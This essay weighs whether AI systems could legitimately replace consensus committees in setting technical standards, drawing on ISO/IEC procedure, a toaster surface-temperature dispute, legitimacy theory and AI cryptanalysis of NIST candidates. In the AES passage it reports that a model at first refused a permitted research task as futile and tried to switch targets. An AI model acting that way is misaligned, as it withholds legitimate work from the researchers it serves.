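# Whether AI systems could legitimately take over technical standard-setting from consensus bodies

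## Technical standards, the bodies that make them, and three tests of legitimacy

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or definitions for products, services or processes. Some standards fix dimensions, such as paper sizes and screw threads, so that parts fit together. Others define how machines exchange data, how a laboratory runs a test, or how hot the outside of a toaster may get. Committees of companies, experts, public bodies and interest groups write most standards. They work within consensus bodies, which are organisations where interested parties agree on a text. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) operate worldwide through national members, while CEN and CENELEC cover Europe. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write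 standards for the web and the internet.

AI systems can already draft technical text and sort large numbers of comments. Few authors have addressed whether an AI system could also legitimately make a standards committee's decisions. Most of the relevant arguments come from writing on public regulation and government by algorithm, and they do not always fully apply because a standards committee is neither a parliament nor a government agency.

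### Why a voluntary document binds

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because a committee published it; the obligation usually comes from a contract, a tender or a statute. A supplier who departs from a standard named in a contract is in breach. If a city names a standard in a tender, bidders who cannot show that they meet it, or something equivalent, lose the work. Legislators sometimes cite a standard in a statute, which makes it compulsory by law.

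The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also obliges members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where those would be ineffective or inappropriate, so it matters which documents count as international standards. The WTO committee responsible for the agreement has adopted six principles for deciding this: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a development dimension. ISO/IEC (2026) list them at the front of their common rulebook, the Directives. Under these principles, drafts and notices must be public, bodies from every WTO member may take part, and the process must not favour particular suppliers or countries. The standard must meet a real regulatory or market need without duplicating or contradicting other international standards, and developing countries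 must have a practical chance to contribute.

Harmonised standards come closest to law. EU product legislation sets essential requirements in general terms, such as that electrical equipment must not produce dangerous temperatures, and the European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI to write the detail. Once the Commission publishes the reference of the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may instead demonstrate conformity by other means, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, judge this difficult if not impossible in practice for firms that want to stay competitive. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards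 as part of EU law. Much of the text originates in international bodies, with about a third of CEN's publications coming from ISO and nearly three quarters of CENELEC's from the IEC.

### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

Since 5 October 2026 ISO and IEC have worked under a single set of procedures, as ISO (2026) announced to its committees in May. The voters are national bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany. Those that commit themselves to active work on a committee are its P-members, short for participating members. A new standard passes through these steps:

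1. *Proposal.* A national body, a committee or one of a few other eligible parties submits a new work item. P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least four of them (five in committees with 17 or more) must also nominate experts to do the work.
2. *Preparation.* A working group of those experts writes a working draft and continues until it reaches consensus.
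3. *Committee stage.* The committee's members comment on the draft for eight to 16 weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. In case of doubt, a two-thirds vote may be enough. The chair can also skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. *Enquiry.* All national bodies vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.
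5. *Approval.* If the committee changes the text on technical points after the enquiry, a final draft normally goes to a six-week vote under the same two thresholds. Nobody may alter its technical content any more. A draft that needed no technical changes skips this vote.
6. *Publication.* The central office corrects remaining errors and publishes within six weeks.

A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically, unless the committee obtains the one extension allowed, which can last up to 12 months.

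The quarter rule can block a draft that clears the two-thirds threshold. If only P-members vote, a draft with 70% support fails because 30% opposed it. Countries outside the committee can also change the result. Suppose 20 P-members split 15 to 5, which is just enough to pass, and ten other national bodies split 6 to 4. Nine of the 30 votes are now negative, so the draft fails. Abstentions are not counted, and neither is a "no" without technical comments, though a "yes" needs no reasons.

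Ballots come late, however, and the rules put consensus before them. ISO/IEC Guide 2 defines consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". The opposition must come from an important part of the interests concerned, and the process must try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, which interests are "concerned" and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. It must address such an objection in good faith but does not have to resolve it, and the objector can appeal. Consensus therefore depends a good deal on a chair's personal judgement, and anyone proposing to hand standard-setting to an AI system has to explain what would happen to that judgement.

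### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF relies on the chair's judgement even more openly. It has participants instead of members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), which the IETF published for information and not as a binding rule, describes the alternative. The chair should ask whether anyone cannot live with option A, and why, because asking whether everyone likes it would draw endless objections. The group then examines each reason and either changes the design or explains why the problem is not worth fixing. When the chair finds that the group has truly considered and answered an objection, there is rough consensus, even if the objector remains unhappy.

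Rough consensus does not depend on how many people take each side, as two of Resnick's examples show. In one, a hundred people support a protocol, and a few point out that it will congest the network and has no way of backing off. If nobody answers that objection, there is no consensus, however many supporters say the document is ready. In the other, a handful of active experts settle on a well-tested algorithm, and a colleague who prefers a more elegant one recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to object. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets none, the chair may declare rough consensus despite their objections. Resnick admits that this is the hardest call a chair can face and that an appeal would be very hard to sort out. Participants also hum for or against an option instead of raising their hands, but only to find out where the discussion should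 start.

Resnick also rules out two kinds of false agreement. One is capitulation, in which tired objectors give up while their technical point still stands. The other is horse-trading, in which two camps each drop a valid objection so that both proposals get into the standard. ISO and IEC partly share this outlook, since they discard negative votes that come without technical comments. But they still count the remaining votes, whereas at the IETF one person's unanswered technical objection is enough to prevent a finding of consensus.

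### A limit on surface temperature, taken apart

A limit on the temperature of a surface that people may touch, such as the metal top of a mini-oven, is a clear example of what a standards committee decides. EN ISO 13732-1, the European and international standard on burns from hot surfaces, provides data to guide whoever sets such a limit, but does not set one itself (ISO, 2006). The limit appears in a product standard, EN 60335-2-9, which covers grills, toasters and similar portable cooking appliances. A 2010 amendment to that standard lets bare metal get 45 °C hotter than the room, so it may reach 70 °C in a room at 25 °C. That limit depends on a measurement, a model of injury, an accepted level of risk and a choice of whom to protect.

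The measurement is the most factual part. A tester runs the appliance under the normal conditions that make it hottest and holds a contact thermometer to the surface. CENELEC's *Temperatures of hot surfaces likely to be touched* (2007), better known as Guide 29, specifies an instrument accurate to 1 °C up to 50 °C and to 2 °C above that. A second laboratory can repeat the test. Still, where to measure is partly a matter of convention. The toaster standard exempted a zone of 25 millimetres around ventilation holes. The Danish Safety Technology Authority's *Non-functional Hot Surfaces Project* (2014), in which authorities from 11 countries tested 196 appliances, found that some manufacturers then built appliances with ventilation areas over a very large share of the touchable surface.

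The model of injury connects surface temperature and contact time to a burn. The values for long contact rest on experiments by Moritz and Henriques with the skin of pigs, which closely resembles human skin. For short contact, Siekmann heated objects until an instrument that registers skin temperature reached the point at which Moritz and Henriques had found that injury begins. Metal passes heat into the skin faster than wood does, so CENELEC puts the burn threshold for one minute of contact at 51 °C for bare metal and 60 °C for wood. For eight hours, the threshold is 43 °C for all materials. For contacts of a few seconds, CENELEC gives a range instead of a single threshold, since sweat, skin thickness and pressure vary and the experiments were imprecise. Some of the values are weaker still. *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2004), ISO's draft of the burn standard, acknowledges that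 data for half-second contacts were extrapolated. All of these are claims of fact, and better experiments could correct them. The decision to guard against burns but not pain is less purely factual, although the drafters explained it by a lack of data on pain.

Somebody then has to pick a point in the band. Skin normally escapes injury below the band, a burn is expected above it, and either may happen inside it. CENELEC recommends values near the lower end where people are likely to touch the surface or children can reach it, and nearer the upper end where contact is less likely. That rule is a judgment about how often a burn is tolerable, given the cost of preventing one, and no experiment can supply it. The 2010 amendment was far more permissive in one respect. If an appliance's construction or size kept the manufacturer from meeting the limit, a warning label allowed the temperature rise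 to double, so bare metal could reach 115 °C.

The contact time a standard assumes depends on whom it is meant to protect. CENELEC allows adults half a second to one second to pull away, children from six to 14 two seconds, children from two to six four seconds, and children under two up to 15 seconds, because their reflexes are too slow. The committee for household appliances excluded children under eight and very sick people, reasoning that they cannot operate a toaster, and settled on 1.5 seconds. The oven standard (IEC, 2014) similarly excludes children playing with the appliance. The testing authorities objected that a child can touch a toaster without operating it, and used four seconds. They also excluded children under two, after sketching a toddler at a kitchen table and concluding that the child could not reach the oven. That conclusion is a factual claim that can be checked, although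 the dispute is otherwise about values.

According to the Danish Safety Technology Authority, the upper edge of the band for bare metal is 43 kelvin above room temperature at 1.5 seconds, and the committee rounded this up to 45. The authorities used the upper edge at four seconds, which is 38. Of the seven kelvin between the two figures, five come from the choice of whom to protect and two from rounding. The authorities' figure was not especially strict. The lower edge of the band, which CENELEC recommends where children can touch a product, would have given 33.

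The test results show how much the value choices matter. Of the 196 appliances, 46 met the limits that the authorities derived from Guide 29 and 47 met the committee's basic limits, so the dispute over contact times hardly changed the outcome in this sample. The warning-label exception, which reflects a judgement about acceptable risk, allowed another 94 appliances to pass on the same temperature readings, for a total of 141.

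The dispute lasted nearly two decades. LVD ADCO's *Recommendation regarding hot, touchable, non-functional surfaces* (2010), from the group in which European authorities coordinate their checks on electrical products, traces it to complaints in 1999. ANEC's *Using consumer appliances in Europe* (2011) argued on behalf of consumers that limits above the burn threshold endanger children and older people. Germany and Norway lodged formal objections to the toaster standard in 2014. Orgalime (2015), an industry association, called the objection disproportionate and warned that it might pull European standards away from international ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/1357* (2017) removed the presumption of conformity from the doubling rule and the ventilation exemption but left the 45 kelvin figure unchanged. Its reasons concerned exemptions, doubled limits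 and labels, not the burn data. More research would narrow the band, but it would not settle whether the limits should account for a six-year-old who wanders into the kitchen.

### Legitimacy and its three tests

A body is legitimate when it has the right to set rules for others, so that they have reason to follow a rule even where they would have chosen differently. Calling a body legitimate in this sense is a moral claim. Social scientists also use the word for something they can measure, which is whether people believe the body has this right. That belief can be mistaken, since people may trust a committee that one industry has captured or reject one that did everything properly. If most respondents to a survey accepted rules made by an AI system, that would be good evidence that people believe the system has the right to make them, but rather weak evidence that it does.

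The usual tests of legitimacy come from political scientists who study the European Union, so applying them to standards bodies already extends them, and applying them to AI systems extends them further. Fritz Scharpf distinguished government by the people from government for the people. Input legitimacy is a rule's claim to be followed because those affected had a say in it, and output legitimacy is its claim to be followed because it works well for them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is open, accountable and transparent. A plainer name is procedural legitimacy, a rule's claim to be followed because it was made openly, fairly and with reasons. Schmidt also argued that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results. In her view, a good procedure cannot rescue a rule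 that fails on both, while a corrupt or secretive one damages the other two kinds of legitimacy as well.

For the toaster standard, the input test is whether parents, older people and small manufacturers had a voice. ISO and IEC leave most of this to the national bodies, which are supposed to take account of all interests in their own country before they vote. An affected party is anyone who bears the effects of a standard, whether or not they help write it, so toddlers count even though they can't sit on a committee. The procedural test is whether the committee answered the comments it received, gave reasons for choosing 1.5 seconds and allowed an appeal. The output test measures the burns prevented and the cost of preventing them. An AI system would most plausibly do well on this test, which appears to be the most objective of the three, but applying it first requires the same value choices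 as before, about whose burns count and how much a cooler oven may cost.

The WTO principles relate to all three tests. Openness and the development dimension concern who gets a say, transparency and impartiality concern procedure, and effectiveness and relevance concern results.

### Degrees of delegation

"Letting AI set standards" can mean very different amounts of power. Five degrees are worth keeping apart, here with the surface limit as the task:

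1. *Assist.* The system searches the burn literature or groups the comments on a draft. People write and decide.
2. *Draft.* The system writes the clause, with blanks or options where the committee has a choice to make.
3. *Recommend.* The system proposes 38 kelvin and gives reasons. The committee weighs that figure against others and chooses.
4. *Decide subject to ratification.* The system settles on 38 kelvin, and the clause takes effect once people approve it. Ratification means approval by people with both the power and the knowledge to refuse.
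5. *Decide outright.* The system sets the figure and it takes effect without human approval. This is full delegation.

Ratification is the arrangement that most easily becomes full delegation without anyone noticing. This happens in practice if the people who ratify cannot follow the system's reasoning or never reject its proposals. It can also happen with a recommendation when the committee has no time to consider alternatives. The degree of delegation can also differ within one clause. A committee might let a system recalculate the burn threshold whenever new data arrive, but still vote on the contact time, and therefore on which children count.

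The current rules of ISO and IEC already allow for the lower end of this scale. Both organizations expect information technology to speed up the work and make the experts' tasks easier. But under these rules, a committee's leadership judges whether there is consensus and national bodies cast the final ballots, so the rules would have to change for an AI system to decide outright.

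## The case for letting AI systems set standards

Germany's standards organisations, DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE, have published what is probably the most explicit description of standard-setting without committee decisions. It appears in *Scenarios for Digitizing Standardization and Standards*, the first white paper from the Initiative for Digital Standards (IDiS), which they have run since 2019. In it, Czarny, Diemer and colleagues (2021) described four ways standardisation might look after ten years, ranging from almost no change to artificial general intelligence taking over from the experts.

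The scenarios follow a scale of what machines can do with a standard. A group at the IEC drew up Levels 0 to 4, and the German initiative added Level 5:

- *Level 0, paper.* Software cannot process the text directly.
- *Level 1, digital document.* The standard is a Word or PDF file that software can store and display.
- *Level 2, machine-readable document.* The file separates content from layout, so software can pick out chapters, graphics and definitions.
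- *Level 3, machine-readable content.* Software can identify each requirement, see how it relates to others and pass it on to a company's own systems.
- *Level 4, machine-interpretable content.* Each item carries information about how to apply it, so machines can carry it out or combine it with other sources.
- *Level 5, machine-controllable content.* Machines amend the standard unassisted and automated processes adopt the change. Review and publication are automatic too.

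Up to Level 4, the scale mostly concerns the form of a standard and how software can use it. AI at Level 4 scans all existing standards for inconsistencies and recommends changes, but committees still do the writing. Level 5 is full delegation, because the process may run without any human intervention.

### How Level 5 would work

Czarny and colleagues imagine an artificial general intelligence system that maintains all standards. Work on a standard begins when a person formulates an idea or the system detects that an existing standard no longer fits. The system learns from installed machines and production lines, weather and room climate, databases, social networks, laws and other documents. It also debates with experts in ordinary language. When a new technology appears, the system builds a formal model of it and checks whether current standards cover it. If they don't, it extends them,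 then checks every other standard for compatibility and adjusts those too.

The system stores knowledge in a network that links different kinds of material, including pointers to outside sources, and that grows into a long-term memory. Products that follow a standard also supply the data used to change it, so delivering the standard and using it become a single phase. A standard for a new technology would cover sustainability, social standards and profitability as well as technical matters.

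People keep a modest role. They describe the functions, shape, size and material of the product they want, and can leave gaps for the system to fill. For a new standard, they can state requirements and conditions, including ecological ones. Experts can argue with the system, but the scenario includes no ballot, appeal or duty to answer objections.

Under this arrangement, the limit for a toaster's metal surface might drop from 45 kelvin above room temperature to 38 because hospital databases showed too many burns. The system could justify that change only if it already had a way to weigh burns against the cost of a cooler toaster. Czarny and colleagues put safety requirements and profitability into the same standard without explaining who would decide how to balance them.

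They present Level 5 as a "visionary target scenario", not a plan, and call it a major departure from current procedures. They say it depends on whether artificial general intelligence arrives and whether people accept it. Acceptance would require users and society to trust that the system had proven beneficial.

The initiative's work in 2026 was on Level 3. Wernicke's (2026) slides on requirements management, *RM*, describe draft rules for writing requirements that software can separate from one another. In one example, he splits a single sentence about plastic pipes into nine statements. He also notes that productive development of content for machine-readable standards had not yet begun. The European bodies have also set Level 3 as a target, according to CEN and CENELEC's *SMART Standards*.

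At its plenary that March, IDiS (2026) warned that relying on AI alone carries considerable product liability risk, whereas AI working from verified standards can produce highly reliable results. This somewhat reverses Level 5, because the standard becomes the fixed reference that keeps the AI reliable. Britain's BSI goes further, saying that "self-writing standards" already exist for connected and automated vehicles, where a software patch can change what a car does overnight. It doesn't name any such standard or explain who approves the text.

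### The argument from results

Few people could name the committee that decided how hot their toaster may get, and nobody elected it. If people have reason to follow its standard, it is largely because competent people wrote it and it works. Anyone who can make standards that work better therefore has a better claim to make them. An AI system that finds errors sooner, reads all the evidence and corrects the text immediately would prevent injuries that a committee allows. Keeping the committee in charge would mean asking people to accept those injuries to preserve a procedure in which most of them take no part.

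This form of the argument compares AI with real committees, which are slow and sometimes captured by an industry, rather than with an ideal committee. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai begin with the same kind of comparison for public administration, citing well-documented errors and biases in human thinking and group decisions that have at times led to tragedies. If their reasoning applies to standards bodies, critics who list the faults of AI systems must also show that the committees' faults are smaller.

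The argument holds only if AI is better at finding errors, the evidence it would need to read exists, fast correction is an improvement, and people agree on what it means for a standard to work. The first condition has much stronger support than the others.

### A flaw that two years of review had missed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is choosing new digital signature schemes, which computers use to check that a message or website is authentic. It wants schemes that quantum computers could not break. NIST is a government agency that makes the final choice itself, so it isn't a consensus body, but it depends on outside experts much as consensus bodies do. One candidate, HAWK, had been through two rounds of expert review over two years. *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) listed it among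 the nine schemes that NIST had picked for a third round based on public feedback and its own reviews.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK that effectively halves the strength of its keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mainly gave advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and no product in use relied on the scheme.

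The correction was also quick. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) reported that an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of publication, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme after about 17 hours. The designers had known since June, when Anthropic told them privately. NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

The evidence comes from more than one model and more than one scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reported results from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks on which researchers tested five models. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group. Anthropic also described progress against a weakened version of a cipher that ISO and IEC have already standardised, although the full cipher remains unbroken. AI systems can evidently help review published standards as well as drafts.

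This evidence supports the claim that AI can find errors that good human reviewers miss, at least where a proposed error is easy to check. Anyone with a computer can run the attack on HAWK and see whether it works. But a companion result, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, took the model a week to find, and two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If a standard changed immediately, there would be no time for a month of human checking, so people would have to trust a second machine to check the change or accept it unchecked.

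The AES work also depended on a researcher who repeatedly sent the model back to the problem. The model's initial responses rejected the task on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and it later tried to switch to another cipher. In the Level 5 scenario, a system that wrongly concludes there is nothing to find might not correct that error for years.

Finding a flaw is also a different job from choosing a standard. Once the weakness was known, HAWK's designers could have doubled the key size to restore the original security, but that would have removed much of what made the scheme attractive. People had to judge whether a safe but bulkier HAWK still met users' needs well enough to deserve a place. NIST still has to choose among the remaining candidates, and it can't tell which is best just from the lack of known attacks.

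The model needed no authority to do any of this. Liu (2025), in *Reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography"*, a message to NIST's public mailing list, had encouraged everyone to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and proofs. Claude Mythos Preview in effect responded to that invitation. The public gained a very able reviewer while NIST kept control of the decisions, so the HAWK case supports using AI to examine standards at least as strongly as it supports letting AI set them.

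### Evidence, speed and what counts as working

An AI system can draw only on data that somebody has recorded. Even with every published burn study, it would still lack data on pain and on half-second contacts. It might find such gaps sooner and design an experiment to fill them. That would be a real gain, but someone would still have to run the experiment before the limit could improve.

Speed is clearly good when a standard contains a dangerous mistake, but many standards are valuable largely because everyone follows the same text for a long time. Two halves of a connector made to different versions may not fit together, and a manufacturer with a large stock of toasters built to the 45 kelvin limit cannot quickly make them meet a 38 kelvin one. Even a system that can rewrite a clause in seconds therefore needs a timetable for introducing the change, and that timetable determines whether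 makers or users bear the burden. Updating may also lock in errors, which is a separate problem with its own evidence.

The deepest problem is deciding what it means for a standard to "work". For HAWK, nearly everyone agrees that the essential test is whether forging a signature is as hard as the designers promise. Toasters have no such agreed test. A system told only to minimise burns would set the limit far below 38 kelvin, and one told only to minimise manufacturing cost would remove the limit altogether. To choose a figure in between, a system needs to know how much money preventing a burn is worth. It could try to infer this from what shoppers pay for safer appliances, but that would give the most weight to people with the most to spend, and none to the six-year-old, who doesn't buy appliances.

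So the argument from results is strong where people already agree on the goal and can check whether a standard meets it. Parts of cryptography, measurement methods and compatibility testing come close to meeting both conditions. Elsewhere, someone has to choose the goal before the system's competence can count in its favour. The most developed legal defence of automated rules includes this requirement. Its claim is that people can choose the goal and leave much of the remaining work to a machine.

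### Rulemaking by robot

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) asked in *Regulating by Robot* whether US government agencies could lawfully let machine learning determine rules. They thought this had already begun in a small way with the traffic lights in Los Angeles. A learning system controls the lights, each light is a rule for the drivers facing it, and no official can really explain why a given light changes when it does.

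For more complicated rules they proposed a simulation, with workplace safety as the example. The steps are roughly these:

1. Officials write a list of possible rules, including the option of no rule, and define the goal that the agency wants to achieve.
2. Programmers build a simulated world of employers who seek to maximise profit.
3. Machine learning works out how those employers would respond to each rule, and so what effects the rule would have.
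4. A simulated agency selects the rule whose predicted effects best serve the goal.

People supply a list of possible rules and a measure of success. The AI system predicts the effect of each rule and picks the one whose predicted effect scores highest on that measure.

Much of the legal argument depends on that division of labour. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may hand some of it to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest", so a goal precise enough for a computer to maximise should pass easily. Courts have been much more hostile to handing such power to private parties. Coglianese and Lehr answer that this objection rests on private parties' self-interest, which an algorithm lacks. Officials specify the goal it maximises, and they can reject its rule, change its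 instructions or switch it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare the algorithm to the thermometer that a food safety official uses when deciding how cold to store fish.

The thermometer is a good comparison for *E* and a poor one for *G*, which is where the toaster dispute lay.

Agencies must also give reasons for their rules. Coglianese and Lehr expect an agency to satisfy the courts by disclosing its goal, optimisation method and input data, because judges usually defer to agencies on complex technical analysis. The public might then learn why the system chose a rule but not exactly how, since a contractor's methods can be trade secrets. In a later article, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), they argued that automated government can meet public demands for transparency and might even gain legitimacy. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese suggested that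 responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than present arrangements.

These arguments do not defend Level 5. Coglianese and Lehr expect people to keep making the most consequential regulatory decisions, because these involve value judgements that are hard to express as a mathematical goal. They want senior officials, not only junior analysts, to understand and control how the system is set up. They also note that if a rule changed whenever the algorithm ran on new data, each change would normally need a new rulemaking procedure. An agency could instead adopt a rule that the algorithm's future outputs will apply, but they concede that this might fail the requirement to give reasons. In a short summary of the article, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) add that officials should keep ways of engaging empathically with the public.

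Some of their safeguards depended on the limits of the technology in 2017. They reassured readers that people would always have to supply the options, because an algorithm could not write a rule from scratch. AI systems can now draft technical text easily, so an organisation must choose to keep human control over *R*. The need for a precise goal is also a weaker safeguard now. A language model can act on the instruction "write a good safety standard for toasters", even though it leaves nearly every disputed question to the model.

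Carrying the argument over to private standards bodies makes it stronger in one way and weaker in another. ISO holds no power from Congress, so the doctrine that limits delegation by Congress does not stand in its way, and its members could rewrite their own rules. The complaint about self-interest even tells against the committees, where companies help to write requirements for their own products. A machine with no stake in the outcome might be the more impartial author, provided that nobody with a stake controls it. (Czarny and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as having "concerns" and "inclinations" of its own. A machine like that would lose the advantage.)

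An agency gets its goal from a legislature and answers to courts, but a standards committee usually has no legislature above it to set a goal. EU product law does set one for harmonised standards, but it is too general to settle whom a toaster limit should protect. ISO could hand the calculation of that limit to an AI system, but manufacturers, consumer groups and national bodies would first have to agree on the system's goal, probably by consensus.

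### Protocols that agents negotiate for themselves

Another proposal avoids the problem of a common goal by letting each party bargain for its own. Marro and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, introduced Agora, a system in which agents built on language models agree on how to exchange data. Two agents begin in ordinary language, which is flexible but expensive because a model has to interpret every message. If they expect to repeat a task, they negotiate a written specification for it, called a Protocol Document. Each agent then writes a simple program that follows the specification, and later exchanges run without the language model. In a demonstration with 100 agents, this cost a fifth as much as natural language alone would have.

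Of these proposals, Agora comes closest to having machines write technical specifications and put them into effect. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a comparison of agent communication protocols, classes it as a "meta-protocol", meaning a small set of fixed rules for agreeing on further rules. People wrote the fixed rules, and the agents are free to decide only what they build on top of them.

Agreement in Agora is also firmer than at Level 5, where standards change continuously while people are using them. Agora's agents refer to each Protocol Document by a content hash, a short code computed from the text. If anyone alters the text, the code changes, so an agent that accepted one version cannot unknowingly follow another.

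Such a protocol does surprisingly well on input legitimacy, because the two agents that follow it also negotiated it. If each faithfully represents its owner, nobody has imposed anything on anyone, as long as the protocol affects only the two parties. But a popular Protocol Document could spread until newcomers have to accept it to communicate at all, which would put them in the position of a small firm facing a standard written by its larger rivals. Other standards affect outsiders from the start. For example, agents for a toaster manufacturer and a retailer could agree on a surface temperature in seconds, without any agent representing the child who touches the toaster.

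## The case for leaving the decision to the people concerned

A standard distributes harm and cost, and people who oppose letting AI systems set standards deny that superior knowledge gives anyone the right to impose these on others. They can still accept most of the argument from results, including that a system may well know more about burns than any committee does. Trade unionists, consumer advocates and political philosophers have all made similar arguments, though hardly ever about an AI system that writes standards. Most had in mind either government by algorithm or the human experts on committees, so some of their objections apply to today's committees as much as to AI.

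### Who bears the harm

In 2024 Claes-Mikael Ståhl, a senior official of the European Trade Union Confederation, objected to ISO's plans for standards on AI and surveillance at work. His Social Europe article *Democracy must set the standard*, which the confederation sponsored, accepts that committees should standardise how to measure noise or radiation. But he considers employers' use of AI on their staff a political question, and he wants unions and employers to bargain over it. ANEC similarly described the safety of household appliances as "not only technical". Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* argues that experts largely decide how much risk is acceptable and which trade-offs are fair in the standards behind the EU's AI Act, and that their choices are then treated as technical compliance.

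The argument carries over to AI because it concerns the question, whoever answers it. Burn data alone cannot settle how many injuries to allow.

The same burn data support very different limits, depending on whom the limit should protect and which edge of the uncertain band is used. For bare metal, the figures that the Danish Safety Technology Authority read off CENELEC's curves range from 29 to 48 kelvin above room temperature. The 48-kelvin limit is set at the upper edge of the band and protects adults who pull away within half a second. The 29-kelvin limit is set at the lower edge and protects a toddler who keeps touching the metal for 15 seconds.

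CENELEC leaves some of these choices open. It gives older people a contact time of one to four seconds, while noting that they commonly use most of the products. For people with physical disabilities, it sets a minimum of one second and asks the committee to consider the disability. Defining a burn also involves a choice. The guide's threshold marks the start of a superficial burn, but Moritz and Henriques also found a higher boundary, beyond which the skin is destroyed and cannot heal. A committee willing to accept blisters in exchange for a cheaper toaster could have started from that higher boundary.

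Committees sometimes avoid choosing. IEC introduced "optional values" for the surface temperature of ovens in 2014, and the 2018 version contained three alternative tables of limits (IEC, 2018). IEC did not list an alignment of the limits among its changes until the next edition (IEC, 2024). The three tables don't prove that three different value judgments lay behind them, but an AI system told to produce a single table would have needed some basis for choosing it.

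Defenders of delegation can answer that people should set the aims and leave the means to the system, as Coglianese and Lehr proposed for US agencies. Suppose that parents, manufacturers and authorities agree on a maximum number of children burned by toasters each year. The system could meet that limit in many ways. CENELEC's guide lists cooler surfaces, coatings, insulation such as cork, guards, ribbed surfaces and warning signs.

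But these means burden different people. Insulation raises the price for every buyer, and a guard may make the toaster awkward for someone with stiff fingers. A warning sign costs the manufacturer almost nothing, but it depends on everyone in the household, including guests and small children, noticing and understanding it. The sign may also be wrong. Of the 196 appliances that European authorities tested, 54 carried a warning symbol, and only 24 of those symbols were correct. ANEC holds that warnings cannot replace safe design, whereas the toaster committee doubled the permitted temperature rise for toasters with a warning label. This dispute over means involved values as much as the dispute over contact times did.

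People could also give the system instructions about means, such as a ban on relying on labels or a cap on the extra cost. Each instruction leaves less for the system to decide, and with enough of them people have more or less written the clause themselves. They would also have to foresee what they might object to. The authorities learned how much the ventilation exemption allowed only when they tested appliances whose makers had exploited it.

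Separating aims from means therefore works for only some clauses. Once people have fixed a temperature limit and the error they will tolerate in checking it, an AI system could decide how accurate the thermometer must be without deciding whose skin the limit should protect. It could not set the limit itself without making that decision.

### A right to a say and to reasons

A second objection is that people who must live under a rule are owed a say in it and reasons they can assess, even if the system chooses exactly the limit that a fair committee would have chosen. The best-known version is in Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. This can happen without anyone seizing power, if officials adopt one useful system after another,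 each for good reasons, until nobody understands how the whole arrangement reaches its decisions.

Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If only good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, and some group knows better than everyone else how to reach them, that group should apparently rule. Estlund rejects the conclusion because people also need a justification that they can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts and reasons as follows:

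1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and to comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

In his view, people need to know more than a system's general purpose. If a tax authority uses an algorithm to pick likely evaders for audit, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail of the computation. For a toaster, people would need to know the contact time the limit assumes and whom that assumption leaves out, as well as that the limit prevents burns.

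Danaher expects this to be very hard to achieve because companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces results that even its developers struggle to explain, and each new algorithm interacts with many others. He was writing about public decisions that the state can enforce, and in his tax example an audit singles out one person for reasons that may remain hidden. A standard set by an AI system would be easier to check. A surface temperature limit is published, and anyone with the burn curves can check whether it follows from a four-second contact and the lower edge of the band, however the system arrived at it.

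That check works only if there is one defensible answer. When 33, 38 and 45 kelvin are all defensible, a sound justification for 45 doesn't show why the system chose it. It may have weighed the costs fairly, or its developer may have tuned it to favour a client.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that power over others normally needs more than a good purpose. It must follow proper procedures, which means clear limits, consistent rules and a way to challenge decisions. The people who hold it must also have the right to it, which Lazar bases on authorisation by those they govern. Under what he calls the publicity requirement, those who give the authorisation must be able to tell that both conditions hold. If citizens could not find out whether a state kept within its powers, they could not hold it to account and would have to take its good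 conduct on trust, even if it always acted well.

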